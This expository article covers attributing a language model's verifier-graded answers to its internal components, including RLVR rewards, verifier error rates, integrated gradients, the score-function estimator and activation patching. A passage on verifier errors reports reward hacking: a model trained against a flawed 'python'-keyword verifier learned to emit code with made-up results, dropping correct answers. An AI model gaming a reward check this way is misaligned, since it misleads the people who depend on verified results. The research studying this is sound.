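# Attributing Verified Answers to a Model's Internal Components When Correctness Has No Gradient

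## How an external check of the final answer becomes a reward

Attribution means assigning credit for a neural network's output to the internal parts that produced it. Researchers usually do this with derivatives, which measure how fast a number the network computes changes when some internal value changes slightly. This method suits a single prediction, but not the common question of whether a language model's long worked solution ended in the right answer. A separate program outside the network usually decides that, and it returns only a 1 or a 0.

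A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws one token and adds it to the text. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and receives a numerical reward, researchers call this probability distribution over next tokens the policy. The trajectory is the whole sequence of tokens the model generates for one question, including both the reasoning and the answer. The verifier is the program that reads the finished output and returns a verdict.

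### From a sum to a verdict

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In the correct solution they print, the model subtracts first to get −661.119, adds 740.756 to get 79.637, and uses a typesetting command to put that number in a box.

The box lets the verifier find the answer in a page of working. Once the model stops writing, a parser searches the text for the box and copies the characters "79.637". A rule then normalises the string, for instance by removing stray spaces, and compares it with the reference answer from the dataset. If the two match, the verifier returns 1; otherwise it returns 0. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, points out that extracting, normalising and comparing each involve a design decision that can go wrong in its own way.

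Agreement has to mean more than identical spelling. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, split the output into a reasoning trace z and a final answer y, and write the reward as

R = 1 if y ≡ y*, and R = 0 otherwise,

where y* is the reference answer and ≡ means "is equivalent to". If the reference is 8/5, a good verifier also accepts 1.6. Some verifiers manage this by parsing both answers into symbolic expressions and simplifying them with computer algebra before the comparison.

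The reasoning trace z does not appear on the right-hand side, so a trajectory in which two errors cancel out and leave 79.637 in the box gets the same reward of 1 as a solution with no errors. The verdict is therefore an outcome reward, given once for the final answer and shared by every token in the trajectory.

### Code, formal proofs and DeepSeek-R1

For code, the verifier runs the program. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give, and the reward is 1 if the program passes the tests. For formal mathematics, the model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from explicit rules. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks the steps and accepts or rejects the proof. In both cases, the model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single bit of feedback.

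*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known example, is a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a model to reason. The company trained an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with only rule-based rewards, one for accuracy and one for format, which it added with equal weight. On 26,000 maths questions, the accuracy reward was 1 if a program matched the model's answer to the reference and 0 otherwise. On programming questions, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the model's code. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Only the accuracy reward is a verdict on the answer, since a model can earn the format reward even when its answer is wrong.

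DeepSeek left written mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also decided against neural reward models, networks that score answers, for its reasoning tasks because, in its experience, large-scale training with them leads to reward hacking, in which the policy drifts towards bad outputs that score well. With rule-based rewards, the share of problems that DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, rewarded each answer relative to the others.

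*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, introduced the name "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards" (RLVR) for this kind of training shortly before DeepSeek's report. It adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback by replacing the learned reward model with a verification function. A correct answer received a reward of 10, a value chosen through pilot experiments, and any other answer received 0. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the function extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the label. The recipe also covered instructions that a program can check. *Tulu 3* acknowledges that others had already trained models on answer matching in mathematics. The gains were modest by later standards. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

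### When the verdict is wrong

A verifier's false-rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects, and its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They deliberately chose 250 maths problems whose answers are hard to check, had three models answer each one, and ran several verifiers over the 750 responses. The false-rejection rates below are 100% minus the recall they report.

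| Verifier in the test by Tao and colleagues | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward (rules, from the verl training library) | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| math_verify (rules, from the verl training library) | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify (rules, separate library) | 61.4% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier (a language model trained to check answers) | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (a reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more) | 8.3% | 46.4% |

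The rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject a great many correct ones. The reward model has the opposite problem, and raising its cut-off makes it accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

On ordinary training data the rules do much better. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on answers to questions from four widely used maths datasets. Average recall, the share of right answers that a verifier accepted, was 86% for the weakest and 92 to 93% for the other two. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was about 99% or more. Precision depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so it is not a measure of the false-acceptance rate. In one false rejection, the reference answer was π/4 and the model had written 45°. Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models, which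 is a problem because the method is meant to make models stronger.

Verifiers reject many correct answers only because of how they are written. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and found that four common verifier set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. White space and punctuation caused 93% of one set-up's failures, so adding a full stop could be enough to get a correct answer rejected. Another set-up accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, and every other off-by-one error on numbers of that size or larger.

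Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a test suite covers only some of the inputs a program might meet. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests. Proof checkers leave less room for this error. Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody had to translate the original problem into that statement. An audit of five Lean benchmarks found some statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove.

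Errors of this sort matter most when the policy can learn to produce them. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that accepted any output containing the word "python", whether or not the sum was right. The model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, such as −33.0534 for the sum above, although it could have added the word to a correct solution. The share of right answers fell almost to zero. When the required word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the front, but it stopped improving below the level it reached with an accurate verifier.

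An attribution of the verdict explains the verdict, including any errors in it. Under the "python" verifier, a perfectly accurate method would give high credit to whatever inside the model promotes code, because code is what earns a 1. With the angle problem, it would count the parts that favour radians as helpful and the parts that favour degrees as harmful, even though both lead to a correct answer. Both attributions would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to read them as accounts of mathematical ability. A researcher can catch some of these mistakes by regrading a sample of the trajectories by hand or with a second verifier.

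### What can receive the credit

While a network processes a token, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Language models do this computation in layers. For each token, each layer passes on a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the hidden state.

A component is any part of these internals that can receive credit. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with two kinds, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single number in the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to re-express a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each number in the longer list is a feature, which ideally stands for something a person can recognise, such as the start of a calculation. Other researchers assign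 credit to attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Suppose F is some smooth numerical output of the model, such as the log-probability of a particular next token, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations of the components. Gradient attribution scores component i by the derivative of F with respect to hᵢ, usually multiplied by a change in that activation:

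score of i = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂hᵢ.

Here h′ᵢ is the reference activation, which represents the component being absent or uninformative. Common choices are zero and the component's average activation over many texts.

This score is weak because it uses the slope at only one point. Suppose F = h₁ × h₂, with activations 2 and 3 and reference activations of zero. The slope with respect to h₁ is 3, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The slope with respect to h₂ is 2, so its score is also 6. Together the components receive 12 units of credit for an output of 6.

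Integrated gradients, which Li and colleagues take from work by Sundararajan and others in 2017, repairs this by averaging the slope along a straight path from the reference activations h′ to the actual activations h:

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at h′ + α(h − h′).

The variable α runs from 0, where every component sits at its reference, to 1, where every component has its actual value. In the example, the slope with respect to h₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path and gives a score of 3. The second component also gets 3. The scores now add up to 6, exactly the change in F. This property is completeness:

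IG₁ + IG₂ + … = F(h) − F(h′).

Completeness holds because each step along the path changes F by the sum of the components' small contributions, and integration adds up the steps. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, so completeness holds only approximately. The scores also depend on the reference activation, and choosing a different one can change the components' ranking.

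### Credit by intervention

Causal mediation analysis uses experiments and needs no derivative. It treats a component as a mediator, a link in the chain from the question to the answer. The researcher keeps the question the same, forces the component to another value, runs the rest of the model, and records how the outcome changes. The new value can be zero or the component's mean activation, which makes the experiment an ablation, or it can be copied from the component's activation on a different question.

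The outcome can be anything that can be recorded, including a verdict on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 62 out of 100 samples, and in 48 out of 100 with one attention head set to zero. The head's estimated effect for this question and this way of disabling it is 14 percentage points. The standard error is about 7 points, so even 100 samples per condition barely distinguish the effect from chance.

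The main obstacle to measuring each component's effect directly is the amount of computation required. Changing an activation early in a solution can change the next token and everything after it, so the model has to write the solution again for each component and each sample. Ten thousand components with a hundred samples each require a million solutions, and in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training a single solution could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues call direct estimation computationally prohibitive for long trajectories. Gradient attribution estimates the same effects with far less computation. It multiplies the slope by the change in activation to predict what the intervention would do if the model responded linearly. One backward pass through the network, which computes the derivatives, covers all the components at once.

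But the estimate requires a smooth F, and an outside program that returns 1 or 0 does not provide one. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem with the score-function estimator, which multiplies the gradients of log-probabilities by the reward and never differentiates the reward. Engineers use the result to adjust a network's weights so that right answers become more frequent. Attribution leaves the weights unchanged and tries to identify which components of the finished model made the answer come out right.

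## A two-step example: no gradient in the verdict, a gradient in its average

The chain of derivatives from an activation to the verdict breaks in three places, and repairing one of them leaves the others broken.

### Where the derivative is lost

The verifier lies outside the computation that the software differentiates. Neural network libraries such as PyTorch compute derivatives by automatic differentiation. The library records every operation on the numbers it is tracking while the network runs, then works backwards through the record, applying the chain rule at each operation. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* puts it as "what you run is what you differentiate". A verifier that searches a string for a box, or starts a compiler, performs no operations on tracked numbers, so the record stops before the verifier starts. Engineers can add an outside program to PyTorch's record as a custom function,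 but they have to supply its derivative themselves.

The verdict has no useful derivative because it is piecewise constant. Suppose a verifier accepts any number within 0.0005 of 79.637, and the model's answer could vary continuously. Moving the answer from 79.637 to 79.6371 leaves the verdict at 1, and moving it from 80 to 79.9 leaves the verdict at 0. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the two edges of the accepted range, where the verdict jumps and the derivative is undefined. A derivative of zero would give every component a score of zero.

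The remaining obstacle is the text itself, because tokens are discrete. The last layer produces a number, called a logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into the probabilities used to draw the next token. The network then converts the drawn token back into numbers for the next step. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) locates the gap at the draw, since everything before and after it is smooth. A "7" cannot be moved slightly toward an "8". According to PyTorch's *Probability distributions*, "It is not possible to directly backpropagate through random samples." Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the randomness, but the output still changes in jumps because a small rise in one logit either changes nothing or replaces the token with another.

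Some derivatives still exist because attention passes hidden states directly from earlier positions to later ones. A researcher can therefore differentiate the log-probability of finished text while treating its tokens as constants. This fixed-token score shows how an activation affects the probability of the text the model wrote. It leaves out other texts the model would have written if the activation had been different.

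Replacing the verifier with a neural reward model gives the software a smooth function to differentiate, but the tokens remain discrete. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered a unit that outputs y = 1 with probability p and y = 0 otherwise, and whose output feeds a smooth function J(y). He noted that the average derivative of J with respect to y need not be related to the derivative of average J with respect to p. For example, J(y) = y and J(y) = y² give the same scores at 0 and 1, so both have average p, with slope 1. But the average derivative is 1 for y and 2p for y². The derivatives differ because the functions differ between 0 and 1, where the unit never produces an output.

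### Two methods for one question

Consider a model that can answer a certain question in two ways. Method A works through the problem step by step and gives a right answer 90% of the time. Method B writes down an answer at once and is right 20% of the time. The first token commits the model to one of the methods, and the rest of the trajectory carries it out. The verifier then returns R = 1 or R = 0. An activation h sets the probability of method A through the logistic function,

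s(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at h = 0. In this toy example h has no other effect.

If the model chooses its method greedily, it uses B when h is negative and A when h is positive. The success rate is a step function of h, with a slope of zero on both sides of the step. If the model samples its method, the expected reward is

J(h) = 0.9 s(h) + 0.2 (1 − s(h)) = 0.2 + 0.7 s(h).

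The slope of the logistic function is s(h)(1 − s(h)), so the slope of J is 0.7 × s(h)(1 − s(h)). At h = 0 this is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175.

| h | Probability of method A | Success rate, greedy choice | Success rate, sampled choice | Slope, sampled choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.2 | 0.283 | 0.073 |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.2 | 0.533 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.500 | tie | 0.550 | 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.9 | 0.567 | 0.175 |
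| 2 | 0.881 | 0.9 | 0.817 | 0.073 |

Sampling divides the logits by a temperature τ before the draw, and greedy choice is the limit as τ approaches zero. The expected reward at temperature τ is 0.2 + 0.7 s(h/τ), and its slope at h = 0 is 0.175/τ. At τ = 0.1 the slope is 1.75, and in the limit the curve becomes the step. A slope measured at one temperature therefore holds only for that temperature.

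The average has a slope even though the individual runs do not. Suppose the sampling routine draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses method A if u is less than s(h). Raising h from 0 to 0.01 raises s(h) from 0.5 to 0.5025. If the random draws stay the same, 399 runs in 400 keep their method and their verdict. The remaining run, with u between 0.5 and 0.5025, switches from B to A, and its chance of success rises by 0.7. The average therefore rises by 0.7/400 = 0.00175, which is a slope of 0.00175/0.01 = 0.175.

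A smaller change in h makes switches rarer, but each switch still changes the verdict by the same amount. In the limit, the derivative along any one run is zero with probability one, while the derivative of the average is 0.175. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) shows the same mismatch for a coin that lands heads with probability p, where the derivative with respect to p is 0 for each flip and 1 for the mean. The mismatch also arises in simulations of many interacting individuals, as *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains.

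### Deriving the score-function estimator

The slope of 0.175 came from a formula for J, which nobody has for a real language model. The score-function estimator finds the slope from sampled trajectories and their verdicts. Write x for the method, p(x; h) for its probability and r(x) for its success rate. Then

J(h) = Σ p(x; h) r(x),

where the sum runs over the possible methods. Only the probabilities depend on h. The derivative of a finite sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

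dJ/dh = Σ r(x) ∂p(x; h)/∂h.

At h = 0 the probability of A has slope +0.25 and that of B has slope −0.25, which gives 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.175. This works for two methods, but a language model has far too many possible trajectories to list. The sum has to become an average over samples, in which each term is weighted by its probability. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the missing weight. Since ∂log p/∂h equals ∂p/∂h divided by p, we can write

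∂p/∂h = p × ∂log p/∂h,

and substitute it into the sum:

dJ/dh = Σ p(x; h) r(x) ∂log p(x; h)/∂h = E[R × ∂log p(x; h)/∂h].

E stands for the average over samples. The single verdict R can replace the success rate r(x) because the average of R over the runs that use method x is r(x).

The derivative of the log-probability is called the score. In the example, the score is 1 − s(h) when the model uses A and −s(h) when it uses B, or +0.5 and −0.5 at h = 0. Williams derived the same expression, y − p, for a logistic unit and named the resulting family of training rules REINFORCE. The formula is older than his work, and the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s.

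Only the probability of the sampled token has to be differentiated, and it is smooth. In code, an engineer multiplies the log-probability of the sampled token by the reward and runs a normal backward pass. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) calls this product a surrogate loss. The backward pass uses only the derivative of this loss, not its value. At h = 0, a right answer gives a value of log 0.5, or about −0.69, whether the model used method A or B, but the derivative is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

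### When the formula holds

Schulman and colleagues require the probabilities to vary continuously with the quantity being changed. The reward can be discontinuous and its formula unknown. Exchanging a derivative with an integral or infinite sum requires further conditions, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* lists: the probabilities must be continuously differentiable, their product with the reward must be integrable and differentiable, and one integrable function must bound the size of the terms for all parameter values. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many trajectories, so the exchange is safe wherever the token probabilities are differentiable.

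The estimator can be wrong when the set of possible outcomes changes. The survey's example is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. Its mean is θ/2, so the true slope is +1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 because it leaves out the new outcomes that appear as θ grows. Ordinary softmax sampling avoids this problem by giving every token a positive probability. But some sampling routines keep only the k most probable tokens, so a small change in an activation can add or remove a token, and the estimator omits that jump. In greedy decoding, where k = 1, whichever token is chosen has probability 1, so its log-probability is constant and the estimator returns zero.

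Under these conditions the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true slope. That slope equals the covariance between the reward and the score, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The covariance is good evidence of cause here, as a correlation often is not, because the sampling routine assigns the method at random, as in a randomised trial. The estimator compares the success of runs that got A with that of runs that got B. In the example, the covariance is the variance of the method choice, 0.25, times the difference in success rates, 0.7.

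### Subtracting a reward baseline

At h = 0 a run can end in four ways. For each, the table gives the estimate from a single run, first using the plain verdict and then using the verdict minus 0.55, the average reward.

| Outcome | Probability | Score | R × score | (R − 0.55) × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.45 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.225 |
| A, wrong | 0.05 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.275 |
| B, right | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.225 |
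| B, wrong | 0.40 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.275 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.175** | **0.175** |
| **Variance** | | | **0.1069** | **0.0313** |

Subtracting a constant b, called a reward baseline, from the reward R doesn't change the mean of the gradient estimate, because the score averages zero. This follows from the probabilities always adding up to 1, which makes their slopes add up to 0. The difference R − b is called the advantage.

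The variance is the mean of the squared estimates minus the square of their mean. Every squared score is 0.25. With the plain verdict, the mean square is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, and subtracting 0.175² gives 0.1069. With the reward baseline, the average of (R − 0.55)² is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so the mean square is 0.0619 and the variance is 0.0313. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the slope takes about 349 runs without the reward baseline and 102 with it.

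The improvement comes from using the failures. The 45% of runs that end in a wrong answer contribute zero under the plain verdict. After the subtraction, a failure with method B counts as evidence for raising h, and a failure with method A as evidence against it.

The average reward is a common choice for b, and Schulman and colleagues note that it usually reduces the variance substantially. The constant that minimises the variance, however, weights each reward by the square of its score: b = E[R × score²] / E[score²]. At h = 0 the squared scores are all equal, so the best constant is the average reward. At h = 2 the model uses A in 88% of runs, and the rare B runs have much larger scores. The average reward is then 0.817, but the best constant is 0.283. Subtracting 0.817 raises the variance from 0.0244 to 0.0458, while subtracting 0.283 lowers it to 0.0159. The usual choice can therefore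 make the estimate noisier when the model strongly prefers the better method. Williams reported that Peter Dayan had found in simulations only a slight gain in training speed from using the best constant, which is also harder to estimate.

A reward baseline must not depend on the choice whose score it multiplies. If b were the run's own verdict, R − b would always be zero, and so would the estimated slope. The baseline can depend on anything that came before the choice. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) proves this for a sequence of choices by averaging over each choice while holding the earlier ones fixed. In a language model, each token could therefore have its own baseline, such as an estimate of the chance of success given the text so far.

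### From one choice to a whole trajectory

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. For tokens x₁ to x_T the estimator becomes

dJ/dh = E[(R − b) × Σₜ ∂log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; h)/∂h].

Williams proved this version for a network that runs for several steps and gets one reward at the end. Schulman and colleagues generalised it to any network of smooth functions and random draws, where each draw's score multiplies only the rewards that come after it. When the only reward is a verdict at the end of the text, it comes after every token, so the same R multiplies every token's score. Williams found the many-step version "especially slow" in simulations, and he attributed this to the way it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

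Suppose that, after choosing a method, the model in the example makes 100 further choices between two equally likely wordings. Each choice depends on h with a score of +0.5 or −0.5, and none affects the answer. The true slope is still 0.175, because the wording scores are independent of the verdict and average to zero. But each wording adds 0.25 × 0.2475 to the variance, even with the reward baseline of 0.55. The total variance rises from 0.0313 to 6.22, and the number of runs needed rises from 102 to about 20,300. A real solution can have thousands of tokens, although most are more predictable than a coin flip, so their scores vary less.

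Arya and colleagues argue that the score-function estimator has high variance because it never compares closely matched runs. Their alternative follows the rare switch and weights the change in outcome by how fast the switch becomes more likely. For a count of successes in n trials, the variance of their estimator grows in proportion to n, while that of the score-function estimator grows in proportion to n³. In a language model, following a switch would mean replacing a token, regenerating the rest of the solution and checking the new answer.

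### From weights to activations

The formula works for activations as well as for weights. Schulman and colleagues state that their theory makes no assumptions about what the parameter represents, and their algorithm computes the derivative at every non-random intermediate value during the backward pass. Williams had already treated networks with deterministic hidden units and random outputs. A language model is usually such a network, because once the text so far is fixed, only the choice of the next token is random. The backward pass starts from the score at the output and uses the ordinary chain rule to compute derivatives at the hidden layers.

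An activation does differ from a weight in one respect. A weight has one value for the whole trajectory, but the network recomputes an activation at every token, and its value depends on the text already written. To say exactly what is changing, add a small number δ to the component's activation and treat δ as the parameter. The estimator then gives the slope of average success at δ = 0:

dJ/dδ = E[(R − b) × Σₜ ∂log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; δ)/∂δ].

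A researcher can add δ at every position to measure the component's influence throughout the solution. Alternatively, they can keep the earlier text fixed and add δ at one position. The average then covers only trajectories that begin with that text, and the earlier tokens contribute nothing to the sum because a later change cannot affect their probabilities.

Each backward pass treats the tokens as constants, so it misses the effect an activation has by changing a token and the text that follows. The estimator recovers that effect across samples, because other trajectories contain the alternative tokens and their continuations, and the verdicts on those trajectories show how well the alternatives did. The same batch of trajectories can be used to estimate the slope for every component. How much this saves over direct intervention depends on the variance, because a component with a weak effect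 may need a very large batch before its slope can be distinguished from noise.

### A slope for the average, not an account of one answer

The slope describes only the effect of small changes in h. At h = 5, the model uses method A in 99.3% of runs and the slope is 0.0047. Multiplying that slope by the full activation predicts that setting h to zero would lower average success by about 0.02, but the actual drop is 0.345. Integrated gradients would recover the actual drop, because it averages the slope along the path from zero to 5 before multiplying by the activation.

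The slope doesn't explain a particular answer, however many samples are used to estimate it. None of the four outcomes in the table gives an estimate of 0.175, and some give estimates with the wrong sign. A run that uses A and fails gives −0.275, although raising h improves the model's chances by construction. Whether h was decisive in a given run also depends on the random draw u. If u was 0.3 and the model used A successfully, lowering h from 0 to −0.5 would not have changed the method, because s(−0.5) is 0.38, which is still above u. Lowering h to −1 would have switched the run to B, because s(−1) is 0.27, which is below u. If u was 0.1, the model would have used A even with h at −1.

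## Single-token tasks, where a continuous score stands in for accuracy

Researchers developed gradient attribution for language models largely on tasks whose answer is a single token. The probabilities for that token are a smooth function of the network's activations, so a researcher can score those probabilities directly, without sampling text or using an outside program to read the output.

The standard example is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the 12-layer GPT-2 small on such sentences, using only single-token names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because a one-token answer makes success easy to score.

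Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference,

m = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

Softmax divides both names' exponentiated logits by the same total, so m also equals log P(Mary) − log P(John). It is positive when the model prefers the right name, which happened in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. Its average over those sentences was 3.56, and a difference that large makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

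The subtraction removes any effect that raises both names' logits equally, such as that of a component that detects that some name should come next. The logit difference is also roughly additive across components, because each component adds its output to the hidden state, and each logit is a weighted sum of the final hidden state, apart from a rescaling step. A component can therefore add a roughly fixed amount to m whatever the others do. This is not true of probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

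### Activation patching

Activation patching is an intervention that copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first uses the clean prompt, "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, in which "Mary gave a drink to" makes "John" the right ending. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. The patching effect is the share of the lost logit difference that the replacement restores:

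effect = (m patched − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted).

If m is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after the patch, the effect is 0.5. Since the prompts differ only in who gives the drink, the experiment finds components that carry this information, not the ones that recognise English or expect a name.

The logit difference can mislead here. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, notes that setting every logit to zero would also bring m from −3 to 0 and give an effect of 0.5, while destroying the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately, to see whether a patch raised the right answer's logit or only lowered the wrong one's.

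### Attribution patching: two forward passes and one backward pass

Each patch requires another run. Attribution patching estimates the results with gradient attribution instead, where hᵢ is component i's activation on the clean prompt and the reference activation h′ᵢ is its activation on the corrupted one. A Taylor series expresses the patched score as the corrupted score plus a term in the slope, a term in the curvature and so on. Attribution patching keeps only the slope:

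change in m ≈ (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∂m/∂hᵢ, with the slope taken at the corrupted run.

Attribution patching gets the activations from one forward pass on each prompt and the slopes from one backward pass starting at m. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching uses about as much compute as four forward passes, which is roughly 30,000 times less.

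The estimate is accurate when the patch is a small change. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it worked well for the outputs of attention heads and badly for the whole hidden state. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with actual effects on a task of completing Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance and were too large by about a factor of two. Even so, on two of three tasks, they were better than an automated search using real patches at recovering the parts of the network that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

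More recent tests show that the errors are uneven. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the test error to four components. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.946 in one robot-control model and 0.089 in another. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure in which important components receive scores that are far too low. Nanda considers such misses worse than false alarms, because a researcher can test a false alarm with a real patch but will probably never test a component that scored near zero.

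### What happens when accuracy replaces the logit difference

Let V be 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise, so that V records whether the model prefers the right name. Like a verifier's verdict, V is constant except at a jump, so putting it in place of m makes every component's estimated effect zero:

(hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∂V/∂hᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × 0 = 0.

Averaging the gradient over a thousand sentences still gives zero, because the gradient is zero for each sentence. Integrated gradients also fails, because the slope is zero at every point it samples along the path. Its scores add up to 0 even though V goes from 0 to 1. Completeness fails because V changes only in a jump.

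Actually intervening on a model does detect jumps in accuracy, but accuracy can still fail to show how much each component contributes. Suppose the logit difference is 2.0, four components each add 0.8 to it, and removing one does not affect what the others add. Together the four add 3.2, so the rest of the network must contribute −1.2.

| Components removed | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
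| None | 2.0 | right |
| One | 1.2 | right |
| Two | 0.4 | right |
| Three | −0.4 | wrong |
| Four | −1.2 | wrong |

Tested alone, each component scores zero when measured by accuracy and 0.8 when measured by the logit difference. If a researcher removes them one after another and measures accuracy, whichever is removed third gets all the credit, even though the four are identical.

Measuring accuracy over many sentences makes it change more gradually, but the problem remains. Suppose removing a component lowers the logit difference by 0.8. If the difference was below 0.8 in 5% of the sentences the model gets right, those answers become wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on how many sentences had a small logit difference to begin with, as well as on what the component does.

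Real components also respond to one another. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name when the heads that normally do it are disabled. Removing a head that contributes 0.8 to the logit difference might then lower it by much less than that, so even a continuous score can understate the head's contribution.

### A continuous score with no slope

A continuous score is not enough if it is flat where the researcher measures its slope. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is attractive because it compares the full output before and after a patch, and so needs no right or wrong answer. But it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its slope is zero there.

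Some researchers run attribution patching in the other direction, taking gradients at the clean run to estimate the damage from corrupted activations. Syed and colleagues explain that KL divergence fails there because the clean output's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value. The gradient at that minimum is zero, so every component gets a score of zero.

In the four-component example, suppose only the two names have nonzero probability. A logit difference of 2.0 gives the right name a probability of 0.881, and removing one component lowers this to 0.769. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.041, but the estimate from its slope at the clean run is 0.

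Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed the method by averaging the slope over five points on the path between the corrupted and clean inputs, as integrated gradients does. The KL divergence has a slope away from the clean run, so the components get scores again. Averaging also helps with other scores that flatten out near the clean run. They tested it on six tasks in GPT-2 small, keeping only the connections scored as important and corrupting the rest. The resulting networks reproduced the full model's behaviour at least as well as those from the single-slope method. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the KL version as a good match for such tests because they often use KL divergence to judge the result. Averaging does not help with accuracy, which is flat on both sides of its jump.

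### The advice of 2023 and 2024

By 2024, researchers studying small models had largely settled when to use discrete or continuous scores. Heimersheim and Nanda advised against using accuracy or rank for exploration, where a researcher patches components one at a time to find out which matter. These discrete scores can miss a component that contributes a lot but does not cross a threshold, or suggest that a component that does cross it is the only one that matters.

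They accepted discrete scores for confirmation, where a researcher has already proposed a set of components, corrupts everything outside it, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. The expected result is close to a yes or no, and accuracy is, "in some sense", what researchers care about.

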